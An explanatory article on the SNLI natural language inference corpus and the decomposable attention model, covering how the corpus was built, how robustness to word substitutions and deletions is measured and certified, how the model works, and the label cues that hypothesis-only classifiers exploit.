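# The SNLI corpus and the decomposable attention model as a testbed for robustness

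## The inference task, the SNLI corpus and what robustness means

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus, which contains about 570,000 such sentence pairs labelled by people. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) presented a small neural network that labelled 86.3% of the test pairs correctly without using word order. Researchers have since used the corpus and the network together to study robustness, meaning how well a classifier's answers hold up when someone alters its input. They replace, add or delete words in the sentences, and for some inputs they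 prove that no change of a given kind can alter the answer.

### The three labels

Bowman and colleagues illustrated the labels in their instructions to the people who wrote SNLI with one premise: "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Hypothesis | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | The dogs may or may not be puppies, and there may or may not be a stick. |
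| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. |

An older name for natural language inference is recognising textual entailment. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the present name spread after Bill MacCartney's 2009 doctoral dissertation. The paper also notes that entailment here usually differs from entailment in formal logic, where a conclusion must hold under every interpretation of the non-logical words. In natural language inference the words keep their ordinary meanings, so "Tom is not overweight" follows from "Tom is thin".

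SNLI is looser still, because its writers were allowed to use their knowledge of the world. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) separates explicit entailments, which follow from the wording and grammar, from implied ones, which take a further step such as logical reasoning or world knowledge. It puts the implied share in SNLI at 9.33%. That low share suits tests that swap words for synonyms, because a true synonym should not change a label that depends on what the words mean.

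### How the corpus came about

Earlier collections were too small or too noisy for training neural networks. Bowman and colleagues counted fewer than a thousand examples in each Recognizing Textual Entailment challenge set and 4,500 training examples in a later set, SICK. SICK was also built partly by automatic methods, which introduced spurious patterns. Another resource held millions of pairs, but their labels were generated automatically.

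A subtler problem was that the right label can depend on whether the two sentences refer to the same event. The premise "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both describe the same sinking, but the right label is neutral if they may describe different ones. Neither convention works for sentences in general. Assuming a shared event would make "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today", since one event cannot be both. Without that assumption, only universal claims could contradict each other.

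Bowman and colleagues addressed this difficulty by tying every pair to a photograph. They took nearly all their premises from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs, and recruited about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A worker saw one caption, without the photograph, and wrote three more: one that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Both sentences of a pair therefore describe the same scene, and the boat sentences would count as a contradiction. A worker given a premise about a dog lying in the grass could assume that "the dog" in the hypothesis was the same animal. The shared scene also rules out pairs as unrelated as the judge and the sandwich. Bowman and colleagues considered the problem of reference greatly reduced, though not completely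 solved.

Workers wrote one hypothesis per label, which kept the three classes almost equal in size. The sentences are short, averaging 14.1 tokens (words and punctuation marks) for premises and 8.3 for hypotheses. The workers' habits of phrasing also left label cues in the corpus, which are words in the hypothesis that predict the label without the premise.

A second round of work checked the labels for about a tenth of the corpus, nearly 57,000 pairs, including every pair in the development and test sets. Four further people labelled each pair, which made five votes with the original writer's. After finding some random guessing in an early batch, Bowman and colleagues restricted this job to about 30 trusted workers. A label that won at least three of the five votes became the gold label, the one that counts as correct. The outcome was as follows:

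| Result of the vote | Share of checked pairs |
|---|---|
| Gold label is the writer's own label | 91.2% |
| Gold label differs from the writer's label | 6.8% |
| No label won three votes | 2.0% |

All five votes agreed for 58.3% of the pairs. Fleiss's κ, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 when raters always agree, was 0.70 overall. It was highest for contradiction (0.77), lower for entailment (0.72) and lowest for neutral (0.60), which fits the vagueness of "might be true". For example, one premise in the development set is "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella", and its hypothesis adds that she is happy and that her costume is a fairy costume. Three people chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction.

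Researchers normally drop the pairs without a gold label. Doing so left Parikh and colleagues with 549,367 pairs for training, 9,842 for development (the set for tuning a system) and 9,824 for testing. The checking focused on the development and test sets. Only about 37,000 of the training pairs were checked, so more than nine in ten training labels are one person's judgement.

Gold labels can be doubtful. Marji, Nighojkar and Licato (2020), in *Probing the Natural Language Inference Task with Automated Reasoning Tools*, found pairs they considered mislabelled, such as "Two young girls hug" with the hypothesis "The girls are happy", which SNLI labels an entailment. *MERGE* (2025), which tests classifiers on SNLI by replacing words, describes a pair about a man and a woman signing books. Three of five annotators thought it followed that "Two people sign copies of their latest novel", though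 nothing in the premise shows that the book is their latest. All the classifiers tested failed on the same 16 SNLI pairs. Across SNLI and two companion test sets, human labels varied a good deal on 66% of the pairs that every classifier got wrong. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, saw a similar pattern in large language models. On a dataset with 100 human labels per item, the models matched the majority label more often where people agreed. Fine-tuned language models now reach about 92% accuracy, according to *Atomic-SNLI* (2026), and some of the remaining errors are probably disputes about the label.

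### Over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity

A classifier can respond to a difference in its input that should not matter, or miss one that should matter. Jia and Liang (2017) drew this contrast in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, which tested programs that answer questions about a paragraph. Image classifiers were already known to have the first fault, since noise too faint for a person to see could change their answers. Jia and Liang showed that reading systems had the second, which they called overstability. Such a system may treat "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as interchangeable because most of the words match.

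Over-sensitivity means changing the answer when the meaning has not changed. For example, the SNLI premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". Replacing "men" with "guys" preserves the meaning, so a classifier that then switches its answer from "entailment" to "neutral" is over-sensitive.

A model is under-sensitive when it keeps its answer, or grows more confident in it, after the information needed for that answer is removed or changed. *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* (Welbl, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from natural language inference, with the premise "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" and the hypothesis "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy". The network chose entailment with 86.4% confidence. Deleting words from the premise raised its confidence to 91.9%, although less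 evidence remained.

Over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity need separate tests, and reducing one can worsen the other. A program that answered "neutral" to every pair would never be over-sensitive, because no change of wording could alter its answer, but it would be as under-sensitive as possible. Robustness to synonym substitution is therefore no evidence that a classifier uses the premise.

Small changes to text are also more likely than small changes to images to alter the correct answer. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but faint noise does not turn a picture of a dog into a picture of something else. Jia and Liang therefore require that a person still judge the stated answer correct and that the altered example stay close to the original.

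### Perturbation sets and the four accuracies

To measure robustness one first has to settle which changes count. The perturbation set of an input is the set of all the altered versions that a test allows. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, define it for synonym changes. For each position i in a text x they fix a set S(x, i) of permitted words, which includes the original word. For a text x with the correct label y, the perturbation set is

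B(x, y) = { (x̃, y) : x̃ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every position i }.

This set contains every text x̃ made by choosing a permitted word at each position. Every such text keeps the label y, so the definition assumes that no permitted choice changes the right answer. If S(x, i) includes a substitute that does change it, a classifier that correctly changes its prediction is marked wrong.

These sets grow quickly because the numbers of choices multiply. With two substitutes for each word, an eight-word hypothesis has 3⁸ = 6,561 versions, counting the original. If the test deletes words instead, each word can stay or go, so a 14-word premise has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 versions. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues report a median of 10³¹ possible versions for the film reviews in IMDB, another standard dataset.

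Four measures recur in work of this kind:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that the classifier labels correctly.
- Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that it labels correctly under every change in the perturbation set. A single failure among thousands of versions loses the example. Computing this share exactly is usually too costly.
- Attack accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a search for harmful changes. The search tries some of the versions and usually cannot try them all.
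- Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which a proof shows that a stated property holds across the whole perturbation set.

The property in the last definition is often that the answer stays the same. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, describe a certificate of this sort as a guarantee, for one network and one test input, that no permitted change can alter the prediction. For this property the measures always fall in the same order:

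certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

An example that counts towards certified accuracy also counts towards robust accuracy, because the classifier labels it correctly and a proof rules out a different answer on any permitted version. An example that counts towards robust accuracy also survives the attack, because the attack searches only permitted versions and the classifier labels all of them correctly. An example that the classifier gets wrong before any change cannot count as having survived, because the unaltered text belongs to its own perturbation set.

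None of these steps works in reverse. An example may survive an attack only because the search missed a harmful version. Another may be safe but lack a certificate, because the usual proof methods use a range of outputs that is guaranteed to contain every output the network could produce on the perturbation set, and that range can be much wider than the true one. If the wider range includes a wrong answer, the proof fails, even if no permitted text leads to that answer.

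In an invented test set of 100 examples, a classifier labels 86 correctly, 40 of those stay correct under an attack, and a proof shows that 2 are safe. Clean accuracy is 86%, attack accuracy 40% and certified accuracy 2%, so robust accuracy lies between 2% and 40%. The outcome is known for 62 examples: 14 were wrong from the start, the attack found a harmful change for 46, and 2 are proven safe. For the other 38, the attack found no harmful change and the proof failed. A stronger attack can lower the upper limit and a tighter proof can raise the lower one, but rerunning the same weak attack doesn't narrow the range.

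The gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy can be just as wide in real experiments. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues trained the decomposable attention model in the ordinary way, then ran an attack that replaced words in the hypotheses of all 9,824 test pairs. Attack accuracy was 40.3% and certified accuracy was 1.4%, which leaves about 3,800 pairs that were neither broken by the attack nor certified as robust. The data therefore don't establish that the network is robust on 40.3% of pairs, or that almost any pair can be broken.

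Certified accuracy can also measure a property other than an unchanged answer. Welbl and colleagues required that the network's confidence in its prediction not rise when words are deleted from the premise. Their certified accuracy is not a lower bound on robust accuracy as defined above, but the same reasoning applies if the attack and the exhaustive check also test this property. For SNLI inputs of up to 12 tokens, they could find the true value by trying every possible deletion. For a network with standard training, the proof method certified 4.34% of the examples, 5.13% passed the exhaustive check, and 5.37% survived a heuristic search. Both bounds are close to the true value, which is low.

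Clean accuracy has to be reported alongside the other figures. A program that answered "entailment" to every SNLI pair would be right about a third of the time, and since nothing could change its answer, it would get the same score on all four measures. The program would be useless, yet its certified accuracy would be far higher than the 1.4% of the network above.

### Why robustness researchers chose SNLI

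Welbl and colleagues say they study natural language inference because its texts are comparatively short, its datasets are large and it has few labels.

Short sentences keep the perturbation sets small and the searches fast. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues ran their attack on the entire SNLI test set but on only 1,000 of the IMDB reviews, because it was too slow on texts of hundreds of words. Welbl and colleagues' exhaustive check was also feasible only for short inputs.

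SNLI's half a million training pairs are enough to train a network from scratch, so a researcher can build a robustness requirement into the training and compare the resulting network with an ordinary one. With nearly 10,000 test pairs, the sampling error on a measured accuracy of 40% is about one percentage point either way, which is small enough to tell most training methods apart.

Because SNLI has only three labels, the last step of a robustness proof only has to show that the correct label's score stays above the other two. When the output is a whole sentence, as in machine translation, there is no such short list of alternatives, and Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues left open whether their proof method could give useful bounds there.

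SNLI covers a narrow kind of language. Captions describe what is visible, and Marji and colleagues noticed that SNLI sentences almost never state what is *not* the case. Skill on the corpus did not transfer well either. One of the networks that Bowman and colleagues trained on SNLI got 77.6% of its test pairs right, but only 46.7% on SICK, which uses the same three labels. A robustness figure from SNLI applies to short, literal descriptions and may not hold for contracts or news reports.

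Welbl and colleagues chose the decomposable attention model as the classifier, although it was about 5% behind the best SNLI systems of the time. It contains many of the layer types found in larger networks, and they saw a proof for it as a step towards proofs for those networks.

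## How the decomposable attention model works

The decomposable attention model treats inference mainly as matching words. It compares small pieces of the two sentences and adds up the results, whereas most neural networks for the task at the time compressed each sentence into a representation of its whole meaning. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a premise in which Bob cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning outside. Matching "Bob" with "Bob" and "cannot sleep" with "awake" is enough to show that "Bob is awake" follows. Matching "thunder and lightning" with "sunny" shows that "It is sunny outside" contradicts the premise.

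### Word vectors and feed-forward networks

The model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. Parikh and colleagues took their vectors from GloVe, a public collection that gives each word 300 numbers based on which other words tend to occur near it. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "dog" and "puppy", have similar vectors. The team scaled every vector to length 1 and multiplied it by a matrix that reduced it to 200 numbers. Training adjusted this matrix but not the GloVe vectors. A word missing from GloVe received one of 100 random vectors. Each sentence also began with an artificial "NULL" word, which presumably gives words without a counterpart something to match.

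A feed-forward network turns one vector into another in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and usually applies a simple function, here ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and constants, which are the network's parameters. The model contains three feed-forward networks, F, G and H, each with two ReLU layers that output 200 numbers. H has one more layer, which outputs a score for each of the three labels.

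### Attend, compare and aggregate

Let a₁, …, aₘ be the vectors of the m premise words and b₁, …, bₙ those of the n hypothesis words. The attend step works out which words correspond. It gives every pair of a premise word i and a hypothesis word j a score:

eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ) · F(bⱼ)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The score is high when F turns the two words into vectors that point in similar directions.

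F takes one word at a time, so it runs only m + n times, and the model computes just a fast dot product for each pair. A more obvious design, a single network that takes both words and outputs the score, would have to run once for every pair, or m × n times. For a premise of 14 words and a hypothesis of 8, roughly the SNLI averages, F runs 22 times instead of 112. The drawback is that F processes each word without any information about the word it is paired with.

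The model then turns the scores into weights and uses them to average the word vectors:

βᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

αⱼ = Σᵢ uᵢⱼ aᵢ, where uᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖⱼ)

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights for one word sum to 1. This operation is called softmax. The vector βᵢ is a weighted average of the hypothesis word vectors, with the most weight on those that best match premise word i. The vector αⱼ is the corresponding average of the premise word vectors for hypothesis word j. Because these are averages, one word can be matched with several others, as "awake" is with "cannot" and "sleep".

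In the compare step, the network G takes each word together with its counterpart from the other sentence:

v₁ᵢ = G([aᵢ, βᵢ]) for each premise word

v₂ⱼ = G([bⱼ, αⱼ]) for each hypothesis word

The square brackets mean the two vectors are joined end to end. G runs once per word, or m + n times in all, so it can take both vectors at once without requiring too much computation.

The aggregate step adds up the comparisons for each sentence and passes the two sums to H:

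v₁ = Σᵢ v₁ᵢ,  v₂ = Σⱼ v₂ⱼ,  ŷ = H([v₁, v₂])

The vector ŷ holds the three label scores, and the model predicts the label with the highest score. Training converts the scores into probabilities with another softmax and adjusts all the parameters together to raise the probability of the correct label. The training data do not indicate which words correspond, so the model learns its alignments from the labels alone.

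The model applies F and G in the same way to both sentences, but H takes the premise sum and the hypothesis sum in a fixed order. The model can therefore learn that "A dog sleeps" entails "An animal sleeps" and that the second sentence doesn't entail the first.

### A worked example

Suppose word vectors have only two numbers and F returns its input unchanged. The premise is "dog sleeps", with dog = (1, 0) and sleeps = (0, 2). The hypothesis is "dog runs", with dog = (1, 0) and runs = (0, 1). The score for "sleeps" and "runs" is 0 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, and the other scores follow the same way. Each weight in the table is a hypothesis word's share of the blend for a given premise word.

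| Premise word | Score with "dog" | Score with "runs" | Weight of "dog" | Weight of "runs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| sleeps | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The weight 0.73 is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72 / 3.72, and 0.88 is e² / (e⁰ + e²) = 7.39 / 8.39. The second alignment is sharper because its two scores are further apart. The aligned vector for the premise word "dog" is

β = 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 1) = (0.73, 0.27),

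and the one for "sleeps" is (0.12, 0.88). G then receives (1, 0, 0.73, 0.27) for "dog" and (0, 2, 0.12, 0.88) for "sleeps".

"Sleeps" aligns strongly with "runs", although a dog can't do both at once. A high attention weight means only that two words are worth comparing. Whether the model treats them as agreeing or conflicting depends on what G and H have learned.

### Size and speed

Parikh and colleagues report 382,000 parameters, which matches the total calculated from their layer sizes. A layer with p inputs and q outputs has p × q weights and q constants. The total below assumes that the matrix for the word vectors has no constants.

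| Part | Numbers in and out of each layer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix for the word vectors | 300 → 200 | 60,000 |
| F | 200 → 200 → 200 | 80,400 |
| G | 400 → 200 → 200 | 120,400 |
| H | 400 → 200 → 200 → 3 | 121,003 |
| Total | | 381,803 |

Most competing systems used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sentence one word at a time and updates an internal record after each word. The decomposable attention model does a similar amount of arithmetic but can process all the words at once. Lan and Xu (2018), in *Neural Network Models for Paraphrase Identification, Semantic Textual Similarity, Natural Language Inference*, rebuilt five networks for comparing sentences and timed their training on a set of tweets. The decomposable attention model took 0.0006 seconds per sentence pair. ESIM, which uses the same alignment method but adds LSTMs, took 22 times as long.

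### Why word order makes no difference

The basic model gives the same output however one reorders the words within either sentence. To prove this, swap the hypothesis words at positions p and q:

1. Each score eᵢⱼ depends only on the two words concerned, so the scores move with their words.
2. Each βᵢ is a sum over all hypothesis words. The swap changes the order of the terms but not the terms themselves, so βᵢ stays the same, and so do v₁ᵢ and v₁.
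3. The vectors αₚ and α_q change places, and so do the comparison vectors v₂ₚ and v₂_q. Their sum v₂ stays the same.
4. H receives the same v₁ and v₂ as before, so its output is the same.

Any reordering is a series of such swaps, and the same argument applies to the premise.

The basic model therefore cannot label both examples correctly in some pairs. Given the premise "A dog chases a cat", it must assign the same label to the hypotheses "A dog chases a cat" and "A cat chases a dog", however it is trained, though only the first follows from the premise. In a test that shuffles words, the model would never be over-sensitive, but it would be under-sensitive whenever the new order changed the meaning.

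Parikh and colleagues also describe an optional addition, intra-sentence attention, which lets some word order in. Before the attend step, each word is compared with the other words of its own sentence, using a further network F_intra:

fᵢⱼ = F_intra(aᵢ) · F_intra(aⱼ)

a′ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(fᵢⱼ + dᵢ₋ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(fᵢₖ + dᵢ₋ₖ)

The model then replaces aᵢ with the longer vector [aᵢ, a′ᵢ], where a′ᵢ describes the word's context, and does the same for the hypothesis. In "cannot sleep", for example, the vector for "sleep" can include information from "cannot".

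Word order affects the model only through d, a learned number that depends on how far apart two words are. If d were always zero, the proof above would still hold. A value of 1 for neighbouring words would multiply their share by e, about 2.7, before the weights are scaled to sum to 1. All distances greater than 10 words share a single value. The model learns something about which words are close together, but it has no direct representation of grammar, such as which noun is the subject of a verb.

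### The 2016 results

The basic model matched the best earlier result on the SNLI test set with about a ninth of the parameters, and intra-sentence attention added half a percentage point. Parikh and colleagues compared it with systems that included these three, all LSTMs with some form of attention:

| System | Parameters | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 252,000 | 85.3% | 83.5% |
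| mLSTM | 1.9 million | 92.0% | 86.1% |
| LSTMN | 3.4 million | 88.5% | 86.3% |
| Decomposable attention, basic | 382,000 | 89.5% | 86.3% |
| Decomposable attention with intra-sentence attention | 582,000 | 90.5% | 86.8% |

Half a point is about 50 of the 9,824 test pairs, a small margin given that Lan and Xu's rebuilt networks typically scored 0.5 to 1.5 points below the published figures. They list less tuning and the use of a single training run among the likely reasons. The extra half point is also weak evidence that word order helps, because intra-sentence attention adds 200,000 parameters and another layer of processing as well as the distance values, and Parikh and colleagues report no version of it without those values.

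The breakdown by label, measured on the development set, includes SPINN-PI, a system that builds up a vector for each sentence by following its grammatical structure:

| System | Neutral | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPINN-PI | 80.6% | 88.2% | 85.5% |
| mLSTM | 81.6% | 91.6% | 87.4% |
| Decomposable attention, basic | 83.6% | 91.3% | 85.8% |
| Decomposable attention with intra-sentence attention | 83.7% | 92.1% | 86.7% |

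The basic model's advantage over mLSTM came entirely from neutral pairs, and the model was 1.6 points worse on contradictions. All four systems did worst on neutral pairs, which human annotators also agreed on least.

Parikh and colleagues concluded that comparing pairs of words matters more than representing whole sentences, at least for this task. Lan and Xu's results support limiting the claim to this task. In their tests, ESIM scored 87.0% on SNLI and the decomposable attention model 85.6%, a gap of 1.4 points. On MultiNLI, a later corpus with more varied text, the gap was 3.3 points when the test genres matched the training genres. Lan and Xu attribute ESIM's advantage mainly to its LSTMs, which take in context and word order, although ESIM also has eleven times as many parameters. Part of the decomposable attention model's score on SNLI may also come from cues to the label in the hypotheses,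 which the model can use without comparing the hypotheses with the premises.

### Where the model went wrong

Parikh and colleagues discuss nine examples chosen to illustrate the model's strengths and weaknesses. The examples show what kinds of errors it makes but not how often.

In one example, a woman "closes her eyes as she plays her cello", and the hypothesis is "The woman has her eyes open." The correct label is contradiction, but both versions of the model answered entailment, as did mLSTM and SPINN-PI. According to Parikh and colleagues, a single critical word also separates the sentences in many of the other pairs that all the systems got wrong. The model probably makes this error partly because opposites such as "open" and "close" occur in similar contexts and so have similar GloVe vectors, and partly because the aggregate step adds the one conflicting comparison to several that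 match well, such as "woman" with "woman" and "eyes" with "eyes". However, a simplified version of the model in the "Natural Language Inference" chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* correctly labels "he is good" and "he is bad" as a contradiction.

Numbers cause a similar problem. For the premise "Two women having drinks and smoking cigarettes at the bar", all four systems labeled the hypothesis "Three women are at a bar" as entailed. Every word of the hypothesis has a close counterpart in the premise except "three", whose nearest match is "two".

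Other errors involve word order. All four systems said that "A band playing with fans watching" entails "A band watches the fans play". The proof above explains the basic model's error, because the model must give the same answer for the reordered hypothesis "the fans watches a band play", which does follow from the premise, apart from the faulty verb ending. But mLSTM and SPINN-PI, which do use word order, made the same mistake, so access to word order is not enough to prevent it.

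Those two systems got a similar case right. Its premise describes horses pulling a carriage that holds people and a dog, and its hypothesis, "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog", reverses the roles. Both versions of the decomposable attention model wrongly answered entailment. The distance values in intra-sentence attention evidently did not supply the word-order information needed to classify this example correctly.

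Intra-sentence attention did correct two errors unrelated to word order. In one, the premise describes two dogs playing with a tennis ball, and the hypothesis describes dogs watching a tennis match. In the other, two kids begin to make a snowman, and the hypothesis is "Two penguins making a snowman". The basic model labeled both pairs neutral, and the extended version correctly labeled them contradictions. Parikh and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the word vectors alone are too coarse to show that playing and watching conflict, and that intra-sentence attention makes up for this by adding context.

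The basic model also avoided some mistakes that the more complex systems made. In one example, the premise describes a dancer performing while a man watches, and the hypothesis says "the man is captivated". SPINN-PI and mLSTM labeled this entailment, while both versions of the decomposable attention model correctly labeled it neutral.

### Why verification researchers chose it

The model shares many layer types with larger networks but has few layers. Its shallowness suits interval bound propagation, the proof method that carries a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network. Welbl and colleagues point out that these limits become looser as a network gets deeper. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) also consider such bounds suited to shallow networks.

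In the basic model, a word passes through eight layers with learned weights, regardless of sentence length: one for the word vectors, two each in F and G, and three in H. In an LSTM, the first word's influence passes through one more step for every word that follows. Jia and colleagues found LSTMs harder to certify than other networks on film reviews, and suggest that this long chain of steps is the reason.

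A robustness proof for this model must bound the attention step. Earlier work on image classifiers had supplied bounds for ordinary layers, which multiply a varying input by fixed weights. In an attention score, both factors can vary, because changing a word alters F(aᵢ) or F(bⱼ). The softmax then makes each attention weight depend on the scores of all the other words. Jia and colleagues derived new bounds for both the multiplication and the softmax, and these bounds apply to any network that uses those operations.

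Welbl and colleagues had BERT in mind, a much larger language model that also relies on attention. The decomposable attention model is far simpler. Its basic version applies attention once, whereas BERT stacks a dozen or more attention layers and connects them with components the smaller model lacks.

### Later versions of the model

Researchers who tested the model's robustness usually rebuilt it, and their versions differ from the original and from one another. The clean accuracies below all come from standard training on SNLI.

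| Version | Known differences from the 2016 basic model | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parikh and colleagues | None | 86.3% |
| Lan and Xu | Different software, less tuning, a limit on the size of each training update | 85.6% |
| Dive into Deep Learning | Word vectors of 100 numbers, Adam optimiser, four passes over the training data | 82.8% or 81.4%, depending on the software library |
| Dong and colleagues | Separate implementation, used as a baseline for defences against synonym attacks | 82.6% |
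| Welbl and colleagues | Softplus instead of ReLU, Adam optimiser, settings chosen for certified accuracy | 77.2% |

Parikh and colleagues trained the model with Adagrad, an optimiser, which is the rule that adjusts the parameters during training. They used four sentence pairs per update and 50 million updates, or about 360 passes over the training data, then kept the saved copy that did best on the development set. The textbook version was trained for four passes, which may explain much of its lower score.

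Softplus is a smooth approximation of ReLU, so it probably accounts for little of the nine-point gap between the original model and Welbl and colleagues' version. Welbl and colleagues chose their settings and when to stop training by certified accuracy, which they report generally lowers clean accuracy. Their 77.2% is therefore a poor measure of how well the architecture can do on unaltered text.

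Jia and colleagues report several changes to the original model. They left out intra-sentence attention, used Adam with 256 pairs per update, and halved the dropout rate, the share of values randomly set to zero during training to prevent overfitting. They did not scale the GloVe vectors to length 1, and they deleted words missing from GloVe instead of giving them random vectors. They applied a ReLU to the word vectors before the attend step. They set the hidden layer size to 300 to match the original, but Parikh and colleagues report 200.

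Some models with this name can use word order. The *decomposable_attention* model in AllenNLP, an open-source software library, replaces intra-sentence attention with an optional component, which can be any network that processes a sequence. If that component is an LSTM, the proof of order-invariance no longer applies.

A gap of several points between two papers' results may come from differences in implementation rather than the method being tested. Comparisons within one paper are safer if all the training methods use the same version of the model.

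## Label cues in SNLI and the single words that exploit them

The wording of an SNLI hypothesis often indicates its label. A hypothesis that starts with "Nobody" is almost certainly a contradiction, whatever the premise, because many crowd workers wrote contradictions by negating the caption. A classifier can learn such cues and label many pairs correctly without comparing the two sentences. An attacker can then easily mislead it by adding "nobody" to a hypothesis that has a different label.

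### How the writing task left cues

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses relied on the same few shortcuts. The three hypotheses below share the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

| Label | Hypothesis | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Make the description more general |
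| neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Add a purpose |
| contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Add a negation |

Entailed hypotheses tend to contain general terms, such as "animal" for a dog or "instrument" for a guitar. Neutral ones add plausible details, using adjectives such as "tall" and "sad", superlatives such as "favorite", and reasons that begin with "because". Contradictions contain "nobody", "no" and "never". They also contain "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity in a photograph, and "cat", probably because many of the captions describe dogs.

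Hypothesis length is also a cue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Workers seem to have written many entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of these habits. The worked example about two running dogs used "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment and added "to catch a stick" to make the neutral hypothesis. Both "animal" and "outdoors" became cues for entailment.

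A label can be correct even when the hypothesis contains a cue. The hypothesis that the woman on the loading dock takes no money for her sticks does contradict the premise that she is selling them. But negation is so much more common in contradictions than in other pairs that a classifier can rely on it instead of inference.

### How strongly a word predicts a label

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, scored each word w by the probability of a label l given that word:

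p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

Here count(w) is how often the word occurs in hypotheses, and count(w, l) is how often it occurs in hypotheses with label l. SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so a word unrelated to the label scores about 0.33. Some words score far higher:

| Label | Word | Score | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | instrument | 0.90 | 20 |
| entailment | least | 0.90 | 10 |
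| neutral | tall | 0.93 | 44 |
| neutral | because | 0.83 | 23 |
| contradiction | sleeping | 0.88 | 108 |
| contradiction | Nobody | 1.00 | 52 |

Rare words can reach high scores by chance. "Opposing" scored 1.00 for entailment on only five occurrences. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by using a smoothed version of another measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(w, l) = log [ p(w, l) / (p(w) × p(l)) ]

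The fraction is how often the word and the label occur together, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. It equals p(l | w) / p(l). If the three labels are equally common, PMI is therefore log 1 = 0 for a word spread evenly across them and log 3, about 1.1, for a word that occurs with only one.

The smoothing adds 100 to the count of each word-label pair. If a word occurs five times, always in contradictions, its smoothed counts are 105, 100 and 100, and its PMI drops from 1.1 to about 0.03. A word that occurs 900 times in contradictions and 50 times with each of the other labels keeps a PMI of about 0.84. The smoothed ranking therefore favours words that are both common and strongly tied to a label.

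Even the top-ranked words occur in only a small share of hypotheses, so measuring the cues' combined effect requires a classifier.

### Classifiers that never receive the premise

A hypothesis-only classifier is trained on hypotheses and labels, without the premises. Since inference depends on both sentences, the classifier should do little better than always picking the most common label, which scores 34.3% on the SNLI test set. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues reached 67.0% with fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and two-word sequences. A version of the decomposable attention model without the premise did about as well. Poliak and colleagues reached 69.0% with an LSTM-based network, and Proebsting and Poliak (2025) reached 72% with BERT in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*.

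Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of classifier on nine other datasets, and one of them, MPE, supports the view that the writing task causes the label cues. MPE also uses Flickr30k captions, but its hypotheses are simplified captions that nobody wrote to fit a particular label. The classifier scored 42.4% on MPE, the same as always choosing the most common label. MPE has only about 10,000 pairs, so the classifier had far less to learn from. But the link between words and labels is also weaker in MPE. The top words for each label mostly scored between 0.5 and 0.7, whereas SNLI's top words all scored above 0.8.

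Background knowledge can also help a hypothesis-only classifier. One SNLI hypothesis describes a person "falling through the ionosphere", which is unlikely to be true of any photograph. Some of the 67% to 72% accuracy may come from such knowledge, although words like "tall" and "because" don't indicate whether a hypothesis is plausible.

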